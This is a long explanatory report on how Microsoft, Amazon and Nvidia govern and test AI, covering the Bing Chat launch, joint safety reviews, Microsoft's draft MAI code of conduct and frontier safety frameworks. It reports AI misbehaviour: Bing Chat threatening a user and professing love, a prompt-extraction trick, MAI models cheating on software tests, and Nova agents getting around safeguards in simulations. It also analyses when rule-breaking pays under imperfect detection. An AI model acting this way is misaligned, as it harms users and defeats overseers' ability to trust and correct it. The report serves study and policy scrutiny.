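Microsoft set up an advisory committee in 2017 called Aether, short for AI, Ethics, and Effects in Engineering and Research. Its members, mostly researchers, engineers and lawyers, study hard cases and recommend what to do, but senior leaders decide whether to follow the recommendations. Eric Horvitz, its first chair, said in 2018 that the committee's advice had already led Microsoft to turn down significant sales.

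In 2018 Microsoft adopted six principles for AI: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. In a policy paper, Microsoft calls accountability the bedrock for the other five. These principles are too broad for engineers to apply directly, so in 2019 the company created the Office of Responsible AI to write detailed rules and review risky projects. Natasha Crampton, a lawyer, leads it. The office's main rulebook, the Responsible AI Standard, also dates from 2019.

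Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes the rest of the structure. The report doesn't describe an unconditional veto for any of these bodies, so the table's last column is partly interpretation.

| Body | Job | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|
| Aether | Advises on new and difficult questions | Can recommend against it |
| Office of Responsible AI | Writes the Standard and reviews sensitive uses | Can set conditions or object |
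| Division leaders and their responsible AI "champions" | Apply the Standard in product teams | Can delay or drop their own products |
| AI Red Team (from 2018) | Attacks products to find weaknesses | Reports what it finds |
| Responsible AI Council | Brings together vice presidents from every part of the business | Its leaders can overrule everyone above |
| A committee of the board of directors | Follows the programme's progress | Oversees the programme, not single products |

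Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, lead the council, which meets every quarter. Scott also oversaw much of the work with OpenAI, so he had a strong interest in getting its models into products. This arrangement isn't necessarily bad, since a council of people with no power over products would be easy to ignore, but it makes the safety system depend on its leaders' commitment to it.

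Microsoft has sometimes refused to sell or build AI systems. Smith disclosed in 2019 that the company had refused to supply facial recognition to a Californian police force for officers' cars and body cameras, because the software would have made more mistakes with women and minorities. Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* covers a later company report that also mentions AI applications Microsoft declined to build. Both cases involve declining work for customers, and stopping one of Microsoft's own flagship products would be a much harder decision.

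### One product under the Standard

Version 2 of the Standard, from June 2022, turned the six principles into 17 goals, each with a list of requirements. Suppose a Microsoft team wants to sell a tool that listens to medical appointments and drafts the doctor's notes. It would go through these steps:

1. **Impact assessment.** Early in the project, the team fills in a form that asks what the tool is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong. The people affected include patients, and relatives who happen to be in the room. Reviewers have to approve the form, and the team updates it at least once a year and before each new stage of release.
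2. **Restricted and sensitive uses.** The team checks whether the office restricts this use of AI. It also has to notify the office if the tool could seriously affect somebody's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or threaten human rights. A wrong dose in the notes could injure a patient, so this tool qualifies.
3. **Sensitive-use review.** Staff from the office work through the risks with the team and set conditions. They might require a doctor to approve every note, for example. The hardest cases go to a panel of experts from across the company.
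4. **Goals and requirements.** The team works out which of the 17 goals apply and what each one requires. The goal on quality of service requires it to find groups for whom the tool may work less well. Another goal requires a plan for dealing with failures after release.
5. **Measurement.** The team chooses its measures, decides what results would be good enough for release, and runs the tests.
6. **Sign-off.** Reviewers check that the team has met the requirements and documented its work, including a list of uses that the tool doesn't support. OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, which carries Microsoft's answers to a questionnaire, defines these "unsupported" uses as foreseeable ones for which Microsoft didn't design or test the system, or that it advises customers to avoid.

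Speech recognition shows why the measurement step matters. In 2020, researchers at Stanford tested systems from five companies, including Microsoft, and found that the systems got an average of 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Crampton later cited the study as a lesson that went into version 2.

Suppose the medical tool gets 5% of words wrong for one group of patients and 9% for another. In an appointment of 1,000 words, that is 50 errors versus 90. If the team had set a maximum gap of two points in advance, it would have to collect more recordings or limit where it sells the tool, but with a maximum of five points, the same tool would pass. The Standard often leaves this choice to the team, which understands the product best but also has a deadline. The process therefore depends heavily on reviewers who are willing to question a lenient target.

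Microsoft rewrote the Standard in the year to June 2026, with help from more than 80 employees on over 30 teams. The new version has core requirements for all models, platforms and applications, and extra ones for particular situations such as agents. Employees answer a few factual questions about their product, and software then assigns a risk level and the matching requirements. This should save a lot of time on routine features, but if the answers produce too low a risk level, the product will skip the stricter checks.

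### What the case numbers leave out

The office handled more than 450 sensitive-use cases between July 2025 and June 2026, almost a quarter of the 1,900 it has received since 2019. More than 30% involved agents or similar tools, and nearly 30% were custom projects for customers. Over the same period, Microsoft put nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features through a broader pre-release review, about ten every working day.

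In 2024, reviews covered every flagship model that Microsoft added to its Azure OpenAI service and every Phi model, according to Microsoft's *Our 2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025).

These figures measure how much work the reviewers do. Microsoft doesn't say how many products the reviewers rejected or delayed, or how often an executive overruled them. The count would be 2,500 whether reviewers had approved everything within an hour or sent half of it back. Microsoft's several case studies, including one about taking a memory feature through sensitive-use review, help a little. But the company picks them, and all the recent ones describe products that it went on to release.

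The AI Red Team carried out just over 100 operations in 2025, 1.5 times as many as in 2024. Even if each operation covered a different product, the team could have attacked only about one in 25 of the 2,500 products and features under review. That may be a sensible use of experts' time, because many of these are small features, but it means that most products depend on their own team's tests.

### What Microsoft checked before Bing Chat

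Bing Chat was a chatbot inside Microsoft's search engine. It ran on an early version of GPT-4, although Microsoft didn't confirm this until March 2023. OpenAI had shared the model with Microsoft in the summer of 2022. When a user asked a question, the software searched the web and gave the results to the model, which wrote an answer with links.

Microsoft described its preparations in *The new Bing: Our Approach to Responsible AI*, a document from February 2023:

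- Red teams tried to get harmful answers, first from the bare model and then from the finished product.
- The company also used a model to play the part of the user in large numbers of simulated conversations. Another model graded the answers against guidelines that experts had written, and people checked a sample of the grades.
- Filters blocked some requests and answers. Hidden instructions at the start of every conversation told the model how to behave, and gave it the codename Sydney.
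- Microsoft released the chatbot gradually, through a waiting list.

This work was serious by the standards of the time, but simulated conversations can only reveal problems that somebody has thought to simulate. The tests focused on dangerous or offensive requests, such as help with planning an attack, and much less on what might happen if an ordinary person chatted with the search engine all evening.

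Microsoft also had some evidence from real users. It told The Verge that it had started testing a chat feature called Sydney in India in late 2020, using earlier models. In November 2022, 11 weeks before the launch, a user posted on Microsoft's support forum that Sydney was behaving badly. When the user threatened to report it, the chatbot answered that this was useless because nobody would listen. Its tone was very close to that of the conversations people around the world would soon be posting.

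The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against rushing the model into Bing without more training to reduce strange and inaccurate answers.

### Ten days in February

Microsoft introduced Bing Chat on 7 February 2023, and more than a million people joined the waiting list within two days. A Stanford student, Kevin Liu, soon got the chatbot to reveal its hidden instructions by telling it to ignore them.

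Then users began to post conversations in which Bing was hostile. One user asked when a film was showing, and Bing insisted the year was still 2022 and called the user rude. Marvin von Hagen, a German student who had also published the hidden instructions, asked Bing what it thought of him. Bing searched the web, found his posts and replied that he was a threat. It added that its own rules mattered more than not harming him.

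The best-known conversation was a two-hour exchange with Kevin Roose, a columnist at The New York Times. When Roose asked Bing about its hidden desires, it wrote about wanting to break its rules and spread misinformation. It then said it loved him and repeatedly told him he was unhappily married.

On 15 February, Microsoft wrote that in chats of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or give answers outside its intended tone. Two days later it limited users to five questions per conversation and 50 a day. It raised the limits to six and 60 within a week, and to 30 and 300 by June. It also let users choose between more creative and more precise answers.

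Scott told Roose that such behaviour would be impossible to discover in a laboratory. That is partly true, because users will always try things that testers haven't thought of. Microsoft also reacted within days. But the complaint from India undermines Scott's defence, because a user had already encountered the behaviour outside the laboratory and reported it. Either the report never reached the people preparing the launch or they didn't think it was important enough. Scott's argument also doesn't explain why Microsoft launched without a limit on conversation length, a simple precaution that took only days to add.

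Competition probably played a large part in Microsoft's decision to release Bing Chat. Microsoft wanted to beat Google, which announced its Bard chatbot the day before the Bing launch. In an email the following month, reported by The New York Times, the Microsoft executive Sam Schillace called it an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about things the company could fix later. Microsoft disbanded its separate ethics and society team that same month.

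### Why long conversations went wrong

Microsoft never published a full technical explanation, but four causes are likely.

A chatbot's model rereads the whole conversation before each reply and predicts what should come next. If the hidden instructions take up 1,000 tokens and each exchange adds 250, the instructions make up 44% of the text after five exchanges but only 14% after 25. Training can teach a model to give instructions more weight than their share of the text, so an early model with little such training would be more likely to drift from them.

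Hostility also tends to continue, because in the text a model learns from, an angry message is usually followed by another. Once Bing had written an angry message, that message became part of the conversation and made another more likely. Microsoft said the model sometimes matched the tone of the questions, so a user looking for a dark side could help produce one.

Long conversations also simply give the model more chances to go wrong. If the probability of a hostile reply is p each time, the chance of at least one in n replies is:

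**1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

If each reply independently has a 1% chance of showing a problem, the chance of seeing it at least once is about 5% over five replies and 39% over 50. A test that uses mostly short conversations could easily miss a problem that occurs often in long ones.

The fourth likely cause is that the model had too little post-training. The writer Gwern Branwen argued at the time that Bing was an early GPT-4 without much of the training on human preferences that OpenAI had given ChatGPT. This fits OpenAI's reported warning well, and it would explain why ChatGPT rarely behaved this way even without a comparable limit on conversation length.

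Web search may have made things worse by giving the chatbot news stories about its own behaviour. This would help explain why it was so hostile to von Hagen, but not why its conversation with Roose turned strange, since search played little part in that.

Limiting conversation length deals with the first three causes, because each new conversation starts with a clean history. It doesn't change the model, and some of the hostile replies came in fairly short chats. The limit was a good emergency measure, but better training eventually allowed Microsoft to relax it.

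Microsoft now addresses this kind of problem in its Sensitive Interactions Policy, which is new in the 2026 report and covers open-ended conversations, memory and personalization. The policy requires teams to prevent human-like behaviour that could mislead users and to help users avoid emotional entanglement, with extra protection for young people. Such a policy would have required the Bing Chat team to test before launch whether the chatbot might declare love to a user.

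### The joint board and the tests in India

Bing Chat also had to pass review by the Deployment Safety Board, a joint body that Microsoft and OpenAI set up in 2021 outside Microsoft's normal structure. The board had members from both companies, but Microsoft's public descriptions don't name them.

The companies agreed on capability thresholds. A model that crossed a threshold needed a review before its first release and before later uses in products. Staff documented the risks they had found, the tests they had run and the safeguards they had added. Microsoft said in 2023 that the board had reviewed several models, including GPT-4. On paper this was a strong check, because either company could object before the other released a new model to the public.

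In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times that Microsoft had tested a new version of Bing in India in late 2022 without the board's approval. Some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Kokotajlo had heard that the board learned of the tests from reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and did nothing to stop the wider launch.

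Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, at first denied this, saying that the tests in India had used neither GPT-4 nor any other OpenAI model. After the article appeared, Microsoft confirmed that Bing had run small tests that mixed in results from an early version of what became GPT-4, and that the safety board had not reviewed the tests beforehand.

The episode also became part of a dispute inside OpenAI. Helen Toner was one of the directors who removed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, a few days before he returned. She said in a podcast in May 2024 that he had repeatedly given the directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. An account by the journalist Keach Hagey, published in The Wall Street Journal in 2025, gives the details:

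- In the winter of 2022, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the joint safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Toner asked for the paperwork and found that it had approved only one.
- The directors learned about the tests in India when an employee stopped one of them in a corridor after a six-hour board meeting. Nobody had mentioned the tests during the meeting.
- In 2023, Altman told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that OpenAI's lawyers had said GPT-4 Turbo didn't need the joint board's approval. When Murati checked, the company's top lawyer denied having said so.

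Toner had fallen out with Altman, so her general judgement of him deserves some caution, but Microsoft has confirmed the tests in India. In all three cases, people at the top of OpenAI either didn't know whether the board had approved something or were wrong about it. A review process can't do much if the people it applies to can decide when it applies. Neither company has announced any penalty for the tests.

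In Microsoft's favour, the tests were small and the companies reviewed GPT-4 before the main launch. But even a small test exposes real people to a model, and the users in this one were probably among the first outside the two companies and their chosen testers to use GPT-4. The test may also have led to the warning on the support forum, though the forum post alone isn't enough to tell which model wrote the replies.

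The board's present status is unclear. The companies' public summaries of their October 2025 and April 2026 contracts don't mention it, and neither does the 2026 transparency report's description of who oversees Microsoft's AI. A joint veto would be awkward now that OpenAI sells its models through Amazon, because Microsoft could use it to delay a competitor's products. OpenAI has its own safety committee, and Microsoft reviews OpenAI's models again before selling them. A separate policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), covers Microsoft's own most capable models.

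### A code of conduct for MAI models

No outside lab shares responsibility for Microsoft's growing range of MAI models. On 14 September 2026, Microsoft AI published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for these models and asked the public to comment within six weeks. Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that the draft is 37 pages long. Reuters reports in *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026) that it had been in preparation for five to six months.

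The Standard covers how Microsoft's employees should build and check products, while the code describes how the models themselves should behave. *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) lists red lines that no customer or user can override. A model must not help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, generate malicious deepfakes, or use deception to escape human oversight. It must also accept correction and shutdown by authorised people.

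Several rules apply to agents. An agent should have only the access it needs and stay within its assigned task. It must stop at an agreed point and get permission before it continues or restarts. If it hands work to other agents, they must follow safety limits at least as strict as its own.

The code ranks the instructions that a model may receive:

1. the code itself
2. the policies of operators, the companies and individuals who build products on MAI models
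3. the preferences of users

Suppose a bank builds an assistant that discusses only bank accounts. If a customer asks for a poem, the assistant declines because the bank's policy overrides the customer's request. But the code overrides the bank's instructions, so the assistant refuses if the bank tells it to hide its actions from auditors.

*Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026) explains that web pages, files and messages from other AI systems have no authority by default. If the assistant opens a document containing an order to email customer records to a stranger, it should treat the order as text, not as an instruction. This is a good rule, but it is hard to train a model to follow it, because the model receives instructions and documents as the same kind of tokens.

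The red line on cyberattacks will probably cause the most arguments. Gibson reports that it covers exploit code, meaning software that takes advantage of a security flaw. Defenders often write such code to prove that a flaw is real, so a strict reading would make Microsoft's own MAI Cyber 2 Flash less useful, but a loose one would greatly weaken the red line. The final version needs to specify who counts as an authorised tester and how a model could identify one.

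### How Microsoft could enforce the code

The code has little force for now. Hennis reports that Microsoft said in September it wasn't yet training models on the code. The company planned to publish a revised version towards the end of the year and use that to guide development from 2027. The draft describes the code as a north star, not a guarantee of how models behave today. The code also doesn't change anyone's legal or contractual duties.

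The most useful idea for enforcement is that a model should fail at a task rather than seriously violate the code to complete it. This addresses a problem Microsoft found when versions of MAI-Thinking-1 cheated on software tests.

But counting a violation as a failure isn't enough to train the behaviour away. Suppose a model can complete a task only by breaking a rule. It earns 0 if it honestly fails, 1 if it breaks the rule and nobody notices, and −P if the grading software catches it. If the software catches a share d of violations, breaking the rule earns this on average:

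**(1 − d) − d × P**

Training discourages the violation only if this is below zero, so P must be greater than (1 − d) ÷ d. If the software catches 80% of violations, a penalty above 0.25 is enough. If it catches 20%, the penalty has to be above 4. With no extra penalty, breaking the rule earns more reward than honest failure unless the software catches every violation. Very large penalties may also teach a model to refuse harmless tasks that merely look risky. Better detection is therefore more useful than harsher punishment, which is a good reason for the code's ban on hiding actions and reasoning.

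The code also applies to fewer products than its publicity might suggest, because it covers MAI models wherever customers use them but not the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others that Microsoft hosts or builds into its products. Two people using Copilot could therefore get answers from models under different rules without knowing it. Hennis advises companies to ask Microsoft which model family is behind each feature, and to treat the code as evidence of Microsoft's intentions, not as a safeguard they can rely on.

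Some of the rules are specific enough for customers to test. A company could give an agent a stopping point and see whether it stops, or plant an instruction in a file and see whether the agent follows it. Other rules are much harder to check from outside, particularly the ban on hidden reasoning. In *Microsoft AI chief* (Herrera, 2026), Mustafa Suleyman says that coordination between the leading labs would mean telling third parties how capable their models are. Testers with that information would know which models to examine most closely, but they would still need access to training records and internal versions to find out whether a model follows the code when it has something to gain by breaking it.

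## Safety tests for the most capable models

A frontier safety framework deals with the harm people could do by misusing a model, unlike a code of conduct, which covers how the model should behave. The frameworks of Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia stem from a promise that AI companies made to governments in 2024.

### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to define the level of risk it would consider intolerable and explain how it would keep its models below that level. If it couldn't do so for a model, it would not develop or deploy it. The companies had until the Paris summit in February 2025 to publish their policies.

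Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Samsung and Naver signed the commitments at the start, and Nvidia joined later. Apple, LG, SK Telecom, NTT and SoftBank did not sign. The commitments are voluntary, and there is no penalty for breaking them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies that had published a safety policy by December 2025. The list includes Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and Naver, but not IBM or Samsung. The commitments apply to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so IBM can argue that its small Granite models don't count.

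### Three frameworks

| | Microsoft (February 2026) | Amazon (February 2025) | Nvidia (August 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those that EU, California or New York frontier laws cover, and some heavily fine-tuned ones | Amazon's own frontier models | All AI products, with frontier models in the top risk class |
| Capabilities tracked | Mass-casualty weapons, cyberattack, autonomy (including AI research), loss of control, manipulation | Mass-casualty weapons, cyberattack, automated AI research | Mass-casualty weapons, cyberattack, manipulation, large-scale discrimination |
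| Trigger | "High" or "critical" on a four-level scale | One critical threshold per capability | Risk class 5 of 5 |
| Who decides | Executives in charge of AI governance, or their delegates | Senior leadership | A committee such as Nvidia's AI ethics committee |
| What follows | Reduce the risk to medium or low, or pause development and deployment | Add safeguards that work, or don't deploy | A detailed risk assessment that the committee must approve |

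Microsoft and Amazon both assess uplift, which is how much a model adds to what a person could do with other available tools. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, found in *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) that most companies use nearly the same threshold for biology: whether a model significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, make or use a biological threat. Amazon's threshold is a model that would let a non-expert "reliably produce and deploy" such a weapon. Microsoft's "high" level begins earlier, when a model meaningfully helps somebody with, say, a science degree to develop and deliver a known weapon.

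Microsoft tests its models in two stages. It first runs general tests of reasoning, planning and coding at several points in training, and then at least every six months. Models that do very well go on to a deeper assessment, in which testers try to bring out everything the model can do by fine-tuning it, giving it tools or running several copies together. Microsoft added loss of control and manipulation to its list of risks in 2026 but has not yet set thresholds for either.

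Nvidia's policy is the weakest of the three. Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, define a frontier model as one that exceeds the most advanced models in existence, and state that Nvidia isn't developing any. The Seoul definition also covers models that only match the leaders. Nvidia scores individual hazards as follows:

**risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (difficulty of detection + unpredictability)**

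Nvidia's risk score runs from 1 to 64, but it does not measure how many people would be hurt. A permanent catastrophe with a very low probability scores at most 1 × 4 × 4 = 16. A frequent glitch that is sudden and unpredictable, but brief and easy to spot, scores 4 × 2.5 × 2.5 = 25, so a team that relied on the scores would fix the glitch first. Nvidia says it would also test frontier models against extreme scenarios, which would help.

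### How Amazon tested Nova Premier

Amazon has published the most detailed test results of the three. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) appeared in July 2025, more than two months after the model's release. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon’s Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) covers Nova Premier's successor. Amazon employees wrote both papers.

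| Test | Nova Pro | Nova Premier | Nova 2 Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio (hazardous biology, multiple choice) | 82% | 84% | 82% |
| WMDP-Chem (hazardous chemistry) | 63% | 66% | 71% |
| ProtocolQA (correcting a faulty lab procedure) | 34% | 48% | 49% |
| BioLP-Bench (the same, with written answers) | 11% | 23% | 24% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 15% | 30% | 29% |
| Cybench, 40 hacking puzzles, without guidance | 2.5% | 2.5% | 10% |
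| Cybench, with guidance | 7.5% | 7.5% | 15% |

Nova Premier did only slightly better than Nova Pro on tests of knowledge but much better at correcting laboratory procedures. The second improvement is more worrying, because practical mistakes are a large part of what stops an amateur.

Amazon then hired Nemesys Insights to write 120 biology prompts. Three experts graded each answer without seeing the others' grades. Nova Premier refused 17% of the prompts, partly deflected 18% and directly answered the other 78. It directly answered 44 (61%) of the prompts that the experts had marked as ones it definitely should not answer. The 78 direct answers averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness. Nemesys concluded that the model routinely showed a capability that was necessary but not sufficient to cross the biological threshold.

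For cyberattacks, Amazon's own security staff tried to get the model to write malware that evades detection and to find unknown flaws in open-source software. They judged it below the threshold. For AI research, METR reviewed the model's attempts at six machine learning tasks and found every solution either didn't work or was clearly worse than the reference solution.

Amazon also ran 100 simulations in which copies of the model worked together or competed. Other models flagged possible misbehaviour, such as getting around safeguards, in 56% of the scenarios, compared with 33% for Nova Pro. Amazon reviewed the flagged behaviour and found that none of it crossed a threshold. But no threshold covers a model that gets around its safeguards, so this result could hardly have stopped the release.

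Amazon concluded that Nova Premier was "safe for public release". That conclusion was probably right, given the model's poor results at hacking and research, but the biology tests were too weak to establish it. Amazon defines its threshold by uplift, but Nemesys graded answers without comparing people who had the model with people who didn't. Amazon's framework also calls for tests of a model's maximum capability, but content filters stopped Nova Premier partway through at least one hacking puzzle. METR noticed filters running during the simulations too, and recommended repeating some tests without them.

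*From Risk Framework to Public Claim* (Samadi, 2026) studies how companies turn concerns about a capability into public statements through tests, internal review and selective disclosure. Amazon's report is a good example, since "necessary but not sufficient" in the biology section became "safe" in the summary.

### Better tests for Nova 2

For Nova 2 Lite, Nemesys ran an uplift study with nearly 800 participants. The study found that the model was below the threshold overall, but that access to it meaningfully improved participants' work on the technical parts of planning a radiological attack. Amazon responded with stronger filters and more monitoring. Amazon did not publish the size of the improvement, so outsiders can't judge how close the model came to the threshold.

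Nova 2 Lite scored 29% on the virology test, where expert virologists with internet access average 22.1%. In hacking, the model solved four of 40 puzzles without guidance, up from one, and most of the four were easy. Krishna and colleagues describe this gain as 7.5%, but it is 7.5 percentage points.

The paper also initially changes the cyber threshold, replacing the "moderately skilled" attacker in Amazon's framework with a non-expert. This makes the threshold harder to reach, because a model has to be more capable to help a non-expert carry out an attack. The change probably had little effect on the verdict, since the final judgement uses the original wording.

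### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025. It imposes extra duties on models that pose "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers can meet those duties by following a code of practice, which Microsoft, Amazon and IBM signed in 2025. Apple and Nvidia were not among the first signatories and have to show compliance in other ways. The code requires a developer to:

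- publish a summary of its safety framework where needed, and give the full version to the EU's AI Office
- assess four risks in particular: mass-casualty weapons, cyberattack, loss of control and harmful manipulation
- send the AI Office a safety report on each model before release
- use independent evaluators, with some exceptions
- report serious incidents

METR (2025) wrote a sample framework based mainly on the code. The code also explains Microsoft's two new risk categories, since the company's change log links that year's revision to the code and to the American laws. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide revenue, or about $10 billion for Microsoft.

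California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Large developers of these models must publish and follow a safety framework, report on each new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law also protects employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is tiny for companies of this size.

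These limits leave out more models than the publicity might suggest. The table uses estimates from the usual rule of thumb, or from processor time for MAI-Base-2:

| Model | Training operations | Above the EU limit? | Above California's? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft MAI-Base-1 | 7.0 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| Microsoft MAI-Base-2 | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| Nvidia Nemotron 3 Ultra | 6.6 × 10²⁴ | No | No |

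Ergo would exceed the EU limit if Amazon trained it on more than about 30 trillion tokens, but it would need about 300 trillion to exceed California's. Reinforcement learning also counts toward both limits, and could put MAI-Thinking-1, which Microsoft built from MAI-Base-1, over the EU's. But unless these companies have privately trained much larger models, SB 53's main duties probably don't apply to them yet.

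The AI Act also requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. AI Accountability Lab's *Amazon Nova 2* reports that its reviewers could not find one for that model.

### What Microsoft and Amazon disclosed about newer models

Microsoft AI's launch post for MAI-Thinking-1 covers safety training but gives no test results on weapons, cyberattacks or autonomy. Microsoft also does not appear to have published such results for its cybersecurity models, MAI Cyber 1 Flash and MAI Cyber 2 Flash. In its framework, Microsoft promises to publish each covered model's evaluations and risk level, except for sensitive details.

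Microsoft may not consider these models covered, because its first screening is based on the laws' definitions. The framework also covers fine-tuning, but only when the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the base model's training compute. For MAI-Base-1 that is about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations, far more than a developer needs to specialize a general model in hacking. Microsoft's ordinary release reviews still apply, but a small model built to find security flaws should get a cyberattack assessment regardless of its training compute.

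Amazon's framework commits it to publishing safety information for each frontier model launch. Its announcement of Ergo concentrates on coding ability, speed and cost. The most useful safety result for Ergo would be how well it can hack without filters, because users can run it that way.

### Thresholds for public weights

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) describes two thresholds that companies apply in sequence. A model crosses the first if it could enable extreme harm without additional safeguards. Companies use the second to decide whether the risk is acceptable for training or deployment. For a hosted model, they assess that risk after adding their safeguards.

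When a model's weights are public, the second threshold becomes largely the same as the first. Amazon's page for Ergo on Hugging Face includes ready-made commands for running the model on other people's machines, where Amazon's filters and monitoring don't apply. Amazon could respond to the radiological finding on Nova 2 Lite by strengthening its filters, but that would have no effect on a downloaded copy of Ergo.

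Some safeguards are built into a model's weights and are released with them. Amazon removes dangerous material from training data and tries to make its models resist malicious fine-tuning. To test these protections, it would have to let skilled people try to undo them before release. It would also need a wide safety margin, because users will find better tools and methods later.

Releasing a model's weights also changes what other developers' thresholds mean. Microsoft and Amazon measure uplift against tools that are already available, and Microsoft expressly includes open-weight models among them. Each capable open model therefore raises the baseline, so the next model can be more dangerous without adding much uplift. This is reasonable for a single release, since withholding a model achieves little if an equally good one is freely available. But a series of small increases could take the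 whole industry past a level of danger that no company would have accepted in a single step.

### How outsiders grade the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades the companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance, with scores ranging from 8% to 35%. A score of 8% is low even for a young field, though low scores were to be expected because the older industries have had decades to develop their methods.

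METR checks companies' policies for particular elements. It finds that Microsoft's policy sets conditions for halting both deployment and development, while Amazon's sets them only for deployment and Nvidia's only for development. Nvidia's policy also lacks a plan for bringing out a model's full capabilities during tests.

Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* concludes that companies' frameworks have "weak teeth" because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear decision authority. It names five other developers, but much of the criticism also applies to the three companies discussed here. None of them sets a numerical limit on catastrophic risk, and in all three, people inside the company make the final decision.

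The companies mostly answer such criticism in the frameworks themselves. Microsoft argues that it needs the flexibility of qualitative thresholds while the science is young. Nvidia admits that its simple risk classes may be unreliable but considers them a better guide than training compute. Microsoft has a point, since a precise number based on poor tests would give false confidence, but flexible wording is most useful to a company when a valuable model is close to a threshold.

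### AI that improves AI

In November 2026, Mustafa Suleyman called AI that improves AI a dangerous capability, and Abhijith M B pointed out that Microsoft was still racing towards the frontier. Microsoft's framework also treats this capability as dangerous. It rates a model "critical" if the model can fully automate AI research and development at a fraction of the labour cost and greatly speed it up. The rating is "high" if the model can do several days' worth of varied work and recover from complex errors, or handle the vast majority of coding tasks as well as an expert. At either level, Microsoft has to reduce the risk to medium before release, and pause development and deployment if it can't.

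Amazon acts much later, only once a model can replace human researchers and fully automate their work. A model that did nine-tenths of that work would not meet the threshold.

Microsoft's rule will be hard to apply. A model at the medium level does a few hours' work and needs a person to sort out complicated errors, but customers want coding agents that don't need that help. Having models refuse requests for AI research doesn't help much, because that research is largely ordinary programming. If a model reached the "high" level, Microsoft would have to hold back a product that works well or decide that other safeguards make it acceptable. The framework leaves that judgement to Microsoft's executives.

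The danger Suleyman describes also begins before release, when a developer uses one model to build the next. For this reason, METR considered how long Amazon might have used Nova 2 Lite internally before releasing it. Microsoft screens its models during training and promises to pause if it can't control a risk, but its framework's formal approval step covers deployment, and there is no separate approval for using a "high" model internally to develop its successor.

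## Amazon's responsible AI practice, from Rekognition to Bedrock Guardrails

Amazon published its policy on catastrophic risks in 2025, but critics had been testing its AI for everyday harms since 2018. They started with Rekognition, an image analysis service that Amazon launched in 2016 and rents to companies and governments.

### Classifying a face and matching it

Rekognition offers both facial analysis and facial recognition. Facial analysis labels a face, for example as smiling, wearing glasses, or male or female. Facial recognition compares faces. *Note to Press* (2019), from ITIF, a think tank that took Amazon's side, divides recognition into one-to-one matching, which checks whether two photos show the same person, and one-to-many matching, which searches a database for similar faces. Unlocking a phone requires one-to-one matching, while looking for a suspect usually requires one-to-many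 matching.

To match faces, Rekognition turns each one into a list of numbers and calculates how similar two lists are, on a scale up to 100%. The customer chooses a threshold, and the software reports only the matches that score above it. A score of 99% doesn't mean the match has a 99% chance of being right.

### The ACLU's test and the choice of threshold

In July 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) loaded 25,000 public arrest photos into Rekognition and searched them for every member of the US Congress, using Amazon's default threshold of 80%. Snow (2018), in *Amazon’s Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots*, reports that the test, which cost $12.33, matched 28 of the 535 members to somebody else's arrest photo.

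Of the 28 false matches, 11 (nearly 40%) were of people of colour, who made up 20% of Congress. If race made no difference, a share at least that high would occur less than 2% of the time. But Snow does not give the racial make-up of the arrest photos. If Black people were overrepresented in them, Black members of Congress would have had more potential lookalikes, and so more false matches, even with unbiased software.

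Amazon replied that the ACLU had set the threshold too low for police work. Suppose a police force searches for 1,000 people, 300 of whom are in its database of 25,000 photos. At the ACLU's rate, it would get about 52 false matches. Suppose also that this threshold finds 95% of the people who are in the database, while a higher one finds 85% but cuts false matches by a factor of 50:

| Threshold | Correct matches | Missed matches | False matches |
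|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 285 | 15 | 52 |
| Higher | 255 | 45 | 1 |

The higher threshold avoids 51 false matches and loses 30 correct ones. That is clearly worth it if a match sends armed officers after somebody, but less clearly so if a detective will check every lead. With a database of a million photos, each search would make 40 times as many comparisons, so even the higher threshold would produce about 40 false matches.

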